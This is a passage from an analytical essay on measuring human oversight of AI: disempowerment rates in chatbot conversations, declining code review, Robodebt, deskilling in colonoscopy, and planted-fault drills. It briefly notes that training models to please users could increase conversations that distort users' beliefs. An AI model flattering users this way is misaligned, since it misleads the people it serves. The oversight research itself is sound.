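The researchers found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two dangers was rarer. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

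These rates describe potential rather than proven harm. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. The true rates may be higher because people who regret following advice don't always come back to say so. But rates this low are sensitive to rating errors. If the method wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%.

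Among conversations that users submitted feedback on, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues are unsure why, since the kind of people who send feedback may have changed. Users also rated these conversations higher than average, so a company that trains its models to please users might make the problem worse.

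The study shows that researchers can track something as personal as judgement on a large scale. But it has two weaknesses as a control variable for oversight. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement without Anthropic's private data. Its definition of disempowerment also excludes most loss of skill, on the reasoning that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation has lost no real power. A benefits clerk who can no longer assess a claim might not count as disempowered either, even though the office would have lost a possible overseer.

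Surveys of trust would be cheaper, but they are a poor substitute. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) reports a study in which 56 participants, mostly engineering students, said how they would use an AI system for a similar task in the future. In 58.7% of 392 trials, they chose to use it and check the result. Even at the highest level of trust, more chose to check than to delegate fully. However, these were stated intentions, and the silent approvals at the software company suggest that busy people may check less than they intend to.

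### From single firms to a society

Combining figures from different organisations can mislead. Suppose a bank uses AI for 1,000 decisions a day and people review 90% of them, while an online shop uses it for 9,000 and people review 10%. The average of the two rates is 50%, but people review only 18% of the 10,000 decisions. Even the 18% figure might cause needless concern if the shop's AI only makes minor decisions, such as which shoes to display.

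Capacity can't be added up across fields either. A country with 1,000 more radiologists than it needs and 1,000 too few tax assessors has no overall shortage of experts, but it still can't check its taxes. Organisations may also rely on each other's checks. A bank may assume that its software supplier has tested every kind of loan decision, while the supplier assumes that the bank's staff will catch mistakes.

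Some oversight happens above the level of single decisions. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between people who correct outputs as they appear, people who look for patterns over weeks, and people who enforce the rules. A hospital might stop having a doctor check every scan but start a monthly audit that finds faults no single doctor would notice. Its review coverage would fall sharply, although its oversight might have improved. Poorly designed oversight can also create an illusion of control by making people responsible for a system they have no power to correct.

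Chan and colleagues warn that companies may define tasks and defects differently, and that outsiders may struggle to verify what companies report. They suggest standard methods, independent checks and confidential reports to governments, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide the company with the least human review. If people review 90% of the output at each of nine companies and 10% at a tenth of the same size, the figure for the industry is 82%.

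A government could track a few variables for each important kind of work, as Earth-system scientists track carbon dioxide and phosphorus separately. A society probably doesn't need to combine them into a single total. A statistics office might visit a random sample of hospitals, banks and benefits offices every year and give their staff the same test cases. That would measure whether people can still do the checking, but it would miss links between sectors, such as a single AI model that all of them use.

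### When a measure becomes a target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The software company had made merged pull requests its target, so He and colleagues checked whether developers had inflated the count. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers hadn't split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain, and output rose mainly as developers used AI more, not when the company announced the goal.

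The developers seem to have met the target honestly, but human review, which was not part of the target, declined. A government that set a target only for AI adoption could expect a similar decline. But a target for review coverage would be easy to meet without more oversight. To get from 68% back to 90%, the company would only need people to click "approve" on another 22% of its pull requests.

The ratings below apply the four tests to the main candidates and are judgements rather than findings.

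| Candidate | Responds to pressure | Tracks harm | Independent and repeatable | Resists manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI does or leads | Yes, until close to 100% | Weakly | Not yet | Weakly |
| Human review coverage | Yes | Partly | Yes, where records are open | No |
| Defects found in AI output | Late | Partly | Possible | Weakly |
| Planted faults that staff catch | Yes | Well for errors | Possible | Fairly well |
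| Comprehension audits | Yes | Partly | Possible, but untried | Fairly well |
| Ratings of users' conversations | Unclear | Potential harm only | Not by outsiders | Unclear |

Planted faults look like the best starting point, although they test only for faults that somebody has thought of. Testers would have to keep the faults secret, change them often, and plant them in copies of real cases so that no claimant loses money because of a test. Staff who expect a test may also read more carefully than usual, so a good score would show how well they review when alert. A tired reviewer with 209 changes to get through would probably score lower.

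## What would count as a safe baseline, and can the limit move?

Earth-system scientists can use the Holocene as a baseline without knowing exactly why it was safe. Ice cores and sediments record how stable it was for thousands of years while complex societies lived in it, and most of that record predates the pressures scientists now want to limit.

Oversight has no comparable record. Complex societies have functioned for a time both under emperors who answered to nobody and under parliaments that could dismiss a government, so their history doesn't establish how much oversight is enough. Researchers therefore have to choose a baseline. The candidates are the level of oversight before capable AI, today's level, and a functional standard that specifies what people must still be able to do.

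### The past and the present as baselines

The level of human checking before capable AI resembles the Holocene in that it predates the pressure. But people made many mistakes then. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review by Sánchez (2026) of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, cites an estimate that about 5% of American outpatients, or some 12 million adults a year, receive a wrong or missed diagnosis. A hospital that went back to the old level of checking would bring back those errors too.

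There was also no single level of performance before AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports how often Norwegian doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres during colonoscopies. Before they had AI, the rate for six experienced doctors ranged from about 12% to 37%. Differences between their patients probably explain part of the range, but a regulator would still have to decide which rate to treat as normal.

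Today's level of oversight is easier to measure, but it has already changed. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a much smaller share of code changes in April 2026 than in early 2025. A regulator who took the April 2026 share as the baseline would treat the loss as normal, and one who started a year later might accept an even lower share.

Both levels are still useful for comparison. Offices that haven't yet adopted AI could measure how many planted faults their staff catch now, then repeat the test later. They would learn how much the catch rate had changed, but not whether the original rate was safe.

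### Control as the capacity to change course

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. For humanity, it describes control as the collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine humanity's future. Under this definition, people can be in control without doing every task themselves or supervising every machine closely.

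Their example of resetting a goal is a tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport. A tourist who insists on the original road misses the plane and loses the whole trip, but one who can change the route, the flight or the destination may still save most of the holiday.

Control also exists at different levels. A delivery company doesn't decide how its drivers steer, but it is in control if the parcels arrive and it can change the routes. A society could hand AI many routine decisions and stay in control if people could still change the goals those decisions served. This standard would allow more delegation than a return to past practice.

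The definition suggests a practical test for a single delegation, though this test goes beyond the paper. People should be able to withdraw the delegation without unacceptable losses. To do so, they would have to notice a problem, have the authority to end the delegation, and have someone ready to take over the work. Chin and colleagues recommend part of this, advising organisations to hand work to AI in small, reversible steps and keep a fallback plan.

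One example is Klarna, a payments company whose AI assistant reportedly did the work of 700 customer service agents. It handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for people. But service got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive conceded that the company had cut costs too far and promised to rehire staff. Klarna could rehire because many people can learn to answer customers' questions fairly quickly.

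Withdrawing an AI system can become more disruptive even when the amount of delegation stays the same. Suppose the benefits office that cut its assessors from 30 to three receives 300 claims a day, and each assessor can handle ten. If the office switches off its AI system, the backlog grows by 270 claims a day. If the 27 former assessors can return after 20 working days, the backlog reaches 5,400 claims, or 18 days' work for a full staff. If they have retired and the office needs 240 working days to recruit and train replacements, the backlog reaches 64,800 claims, or 216 days' work.

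That backlog could be a control variable, and a government might set the limit at 30 days' work. The limit would be a political choice, because someone has to decide how long claimants can wait for their money. But officials could estimate the backlog from staff records and check the estimate with a drill.

The functional standard is a weaker baseline than the Holocene because nobody has observed a society that met it for thousands of years. It rests instead on an argument about what people need. Chin and colleagues also let whoever sets a goal decide what counts as achieving it "reliably". They acknowledge that humanity has no central authority to set its goals, and that some social theorists deny anyone can control a political system. They argue that even imperfect steering leaves people better placed than having no ability to steer.

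Their example of control at the scale of humanity is the ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Humanity has done much worse with carbon dioxide, so it may not have fully met the standard even before AI, which makes the standard a goal as well as a baseline.

### Robodebt and the cost of reversal

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a real-world test of whether a government can restore checks it has removed. Before 2015, officials compared benefit recipients' reported earnings with tax records and picked out about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required employers to provide payment details before the department decided whether to demand money back.

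Under Robodebt, the department relied on the tax records without confirming them. According to Information Age, the department divided a person's yearly income by 26 to estimate their fortnightly income, and automatically raised a debt if the estimate didn't match what they had reported. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job, and correctly reported no income while on benefits in the second half. Averaging gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so this person appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits.

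The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, as Mortgage Business reported when the Royal Commission published its findings. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed 20 years to check that many cases. Information Age puts the number of people who received debt notices higher, at 526,000. The government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

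People noticed the fault early. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, notes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, almost three years before the government backed down. The scheme continued despite inquiries by several oversight agencies and repeated tribunal rulings against income averaging in individual cases, both described in Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

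A legal challenge in the Federal Court forced the reversal. In November 2019, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income, and the court found the scheme unlawful late that year. The government settled with the victims for A$1.2 billion in 2020. It could afford the settlement, but the scheme had harmed many of the people it pursued more than they could bear. The Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

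The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several about getting warnings to people who can act on them. It wanted officials to identify tribunal cases that raised serious legal questions and bring them to senior staff, and managers to respond to feedback from front-line workers. It also recommended that the government consider creating a body to audit automated decisions, and that agencies publish the rules and algorithms they use so that independent experts can examine them.

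Robodebt is indirect evidence about AI because its central step was a division that any clerk could do by hand. Reversing it should have been relatively easy, since officials could see exactly what was wrong and the old procedure was only a few years old, yet it took more than four years. Reversal would probably take longer with a system that nobody could explain, in an office where nobody remembered the old procedure, but Robodebt doesn't show how much longer. A capable AI system might also have done better than the averaging rule by recognising that many people on benefits have irregular earnings.

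The case gives better evidence about authority. The department could have required more proof long before it did, and it acted only when an outside court was about to rule. A functional standard therefore has to protect courts and tribunals as well as the skills of office staff. If a government kept thousands of trained assessors but let the same AI system decide both claims and appeals, citizens might have no effective way to make the government change course.

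### How AI can strengthen checking

Thomä and Caldecott expect the limits on AI use to move outwards as institutions grow stronger. For oversight, this could happen if AI tools helped people notice more errors. The best measurements come from medicine, where researchers can count the diseases doctors find and the ones they miss.

In a Swedish trial called MASAI, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two readers in the usual way. Sánchez reports that readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Screening with AI caught about 81% of cancers rather than 74%, gave healthy women no more false alarms, and required 44% less reading. A hospital could spend the time saved on difficult cases, which would increase its capacity for oversight, or it could employ fewer radiologists.

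Finding cancers with AI is different from catching the AI's mistakes, though. In smaller experiments that Sánchez reviews, readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Wrong advice from an AI model misled even doctors trained in AI.

Doctors don't always use good advice. In a randomised trial with written cases, doctors who could consult GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 76%, and those who couldn't scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A better AI system therefore doesn't automatically make its user a better overseer.

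### The Polish study and the attempts to repeat it

AI could also move the limit inwards by weakening the skills people need to check its work. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect among experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at four Polish centres. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the centres introduced AI with 648 from the three months after. All of these examinations were done without AI, but in the second period the same doctors were using it for other patients.

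The doctors found adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, in 22.4% of unaided examinations, down from 28.4%. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, so chance is unlikely to explain it, but its size is uncertain. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

But the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might explain the result. One is workload. The centres' total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors might have missed more adenomas even without AI.

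Nobody appears to have repeated the study exactly. The closest attempt is the Norwegian trial, in which 13 doctors performed 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it.

| Share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
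| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI period were 0.93 times the odds before it (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below that interval, so a loss that large seems unlikely in the Norwegian group, although a smaller loss is possible and the two studies counted different growths.

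Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the loss may fade once people work without AI again, and the oversight would be recoverable, unlike a loss with strong hysteresis. Another possible reason is that AI didn't improve the experienced Norwegians' results, so they may never have relied on it much.

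The result for the inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret. They gained experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of the seven did at most 25 examinations after the AI was removed.

Other colonoscopy studies are more encouraging. According to Pedersen and colleagues, a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues (2026) found that detection without AI did not decline after a hospital introduced the technology, though here too ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) followed six endoscopists and linked training with AI to better examinations later.

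Experiments outside medicine provide stronger evidence of cause and effect, but only for short tasks. Chin and colleagues report three randomised trials by Liu and colleagues (2026) in which people lost an AI assistant without warning. They then solved 57% of fraction problems, while people who had never had the assistant solved 73%. Chin and colleagues also cite Rani and colleagues (2026), who found that tools for detecting misinformation helped people at first, but that after prolonged use the same people detected less of it without the tools. A tool can apparently move the limit outwards while it is in use, then inwards once it is gone.

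The effect also depends on how people use AI. Chin and colleagues describe a study of management consultants in which those who questioned AI's answers or used it for selected tasks gained skills, while those who handed over both the analysis and the judgement did not.

People can also keep their skills but lose the will to check. An effective overseer needs motivation as well as knowledge and the power to intervene. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with relevant expertise 20 minutes to review an AI system's grading of 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and check there, though the study didn't measure whether targeted checking caught more errors.

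### Whether people should practise without AI

Ecologists have found that managers who reduce an ecosystem's short-term ups and downs can increase the risk that it crosses a threshold. *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems* (Carpenter, Brock and colleagues, 2015) shows this in models of a polluted lake, a harvested wild population and a grazed rangeland. Constant conditions deprived managers of information, hid signs that the system was losing resilience, and removed the stresses that might have built up its tolerance.

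If rangers put out every small forest fire, for example, dead wood accumulates until a fire starts that they can't control. Letting some small fires burn makes the forest less tidy from year to year but may prevent the large one.

An AI system that corrects every routine mistake could have a similar effect on an office. Results would stay steady, so managers would learn little about what their staff could do alone, and staff would have fewer chances to practise. A one-day drill without the AI would make results worse but show managers where the weaknesses were. This is only an analogy, since Carpenter and colleagues modelled ecosystems, and a clerk's skill may not behave like a rangeland.

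The medical evidence supports regular practice less clearly than the analogy does. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI, far more practice than most drills would provide, and their unaided detection still fell. The Norwegians worked without AI for a whole phase and showed no clear loss. Longer periods of unaided work might therefore preserve skill better than switching back and forth, but the two studies differ in too many ways to prove it. A trial could test this by randomly assigning doctors to one pattern or the other.

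Practising without AI can also leave polyps undetected. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found a polyp in about eight more patients per hundred when they used AI, so if they practised without it on 100 patients, about eight might leave with a polyp that AI would have helped to find.

Doctors could avoid much of this harm by making their own judgement before consulting the AI. Sánchez similarly proposes that doctors form their own hypotheses before looking at the system's output, but notes that nobody has established how this affects patients. Benefits officers could likewise decide one claim in ten from start to finish before seeing the AI's answer. These exercises seem worth trying because they require few resources and produce a measurement even if they don't preserve skill.

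### Setting a limit that can move

Suppose an office's staff catch 60% of planted faults alone and 80% with an AI tool. Two years later, they catch 45% alone and 85% with the tool. These numbers are invented, but Rani and colleagues' findings suggest that such a pattern is possible. A regulator who tested staff with the tool would conclude that the office could delegate more, but testing them without it would lead to the conclusion that it should delegate less.

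Both results matter because they concern different harms. The 85% shows how well the office protects people from mistakes while the tool works. The 45% better indicates whether staff could take the decisions back, or notice a fault that the tool also misses. The tool is more likely to miss a fault if it uses the same AI model as the system it checks. Sánchez recommends measuring doctors both with and without AI, and the same rule would suit any office that relies on AI to help with checking.

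A limit that moves can still be a boundary if the functional standard behind it stays fixed. A government could require every benefits office to be able to switch off its AI without creating a backlog of more than 30 days' work. An office with many trained assessors could then delegate more to AI than an office with few, and either could qualify for a looser limit by passing a drill. The government would have to repeat the measurements every year or so, whereas the carbon dioxide boundary has not changed since 2009.

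The limit can also fall faster than an office can respond. Suppose an office can safely delegate 60% of its claims without a checking tool and 80% with one. If it delegates 80% and the supplier withdraws the tool, the office is at once 20 percentage points over its limit, and it may need a year to train enough people to get back under it. To delegate the full 80% safely, the office would have to keep a reserve of trained assessors, whose wages would offset part of the tool's savings.
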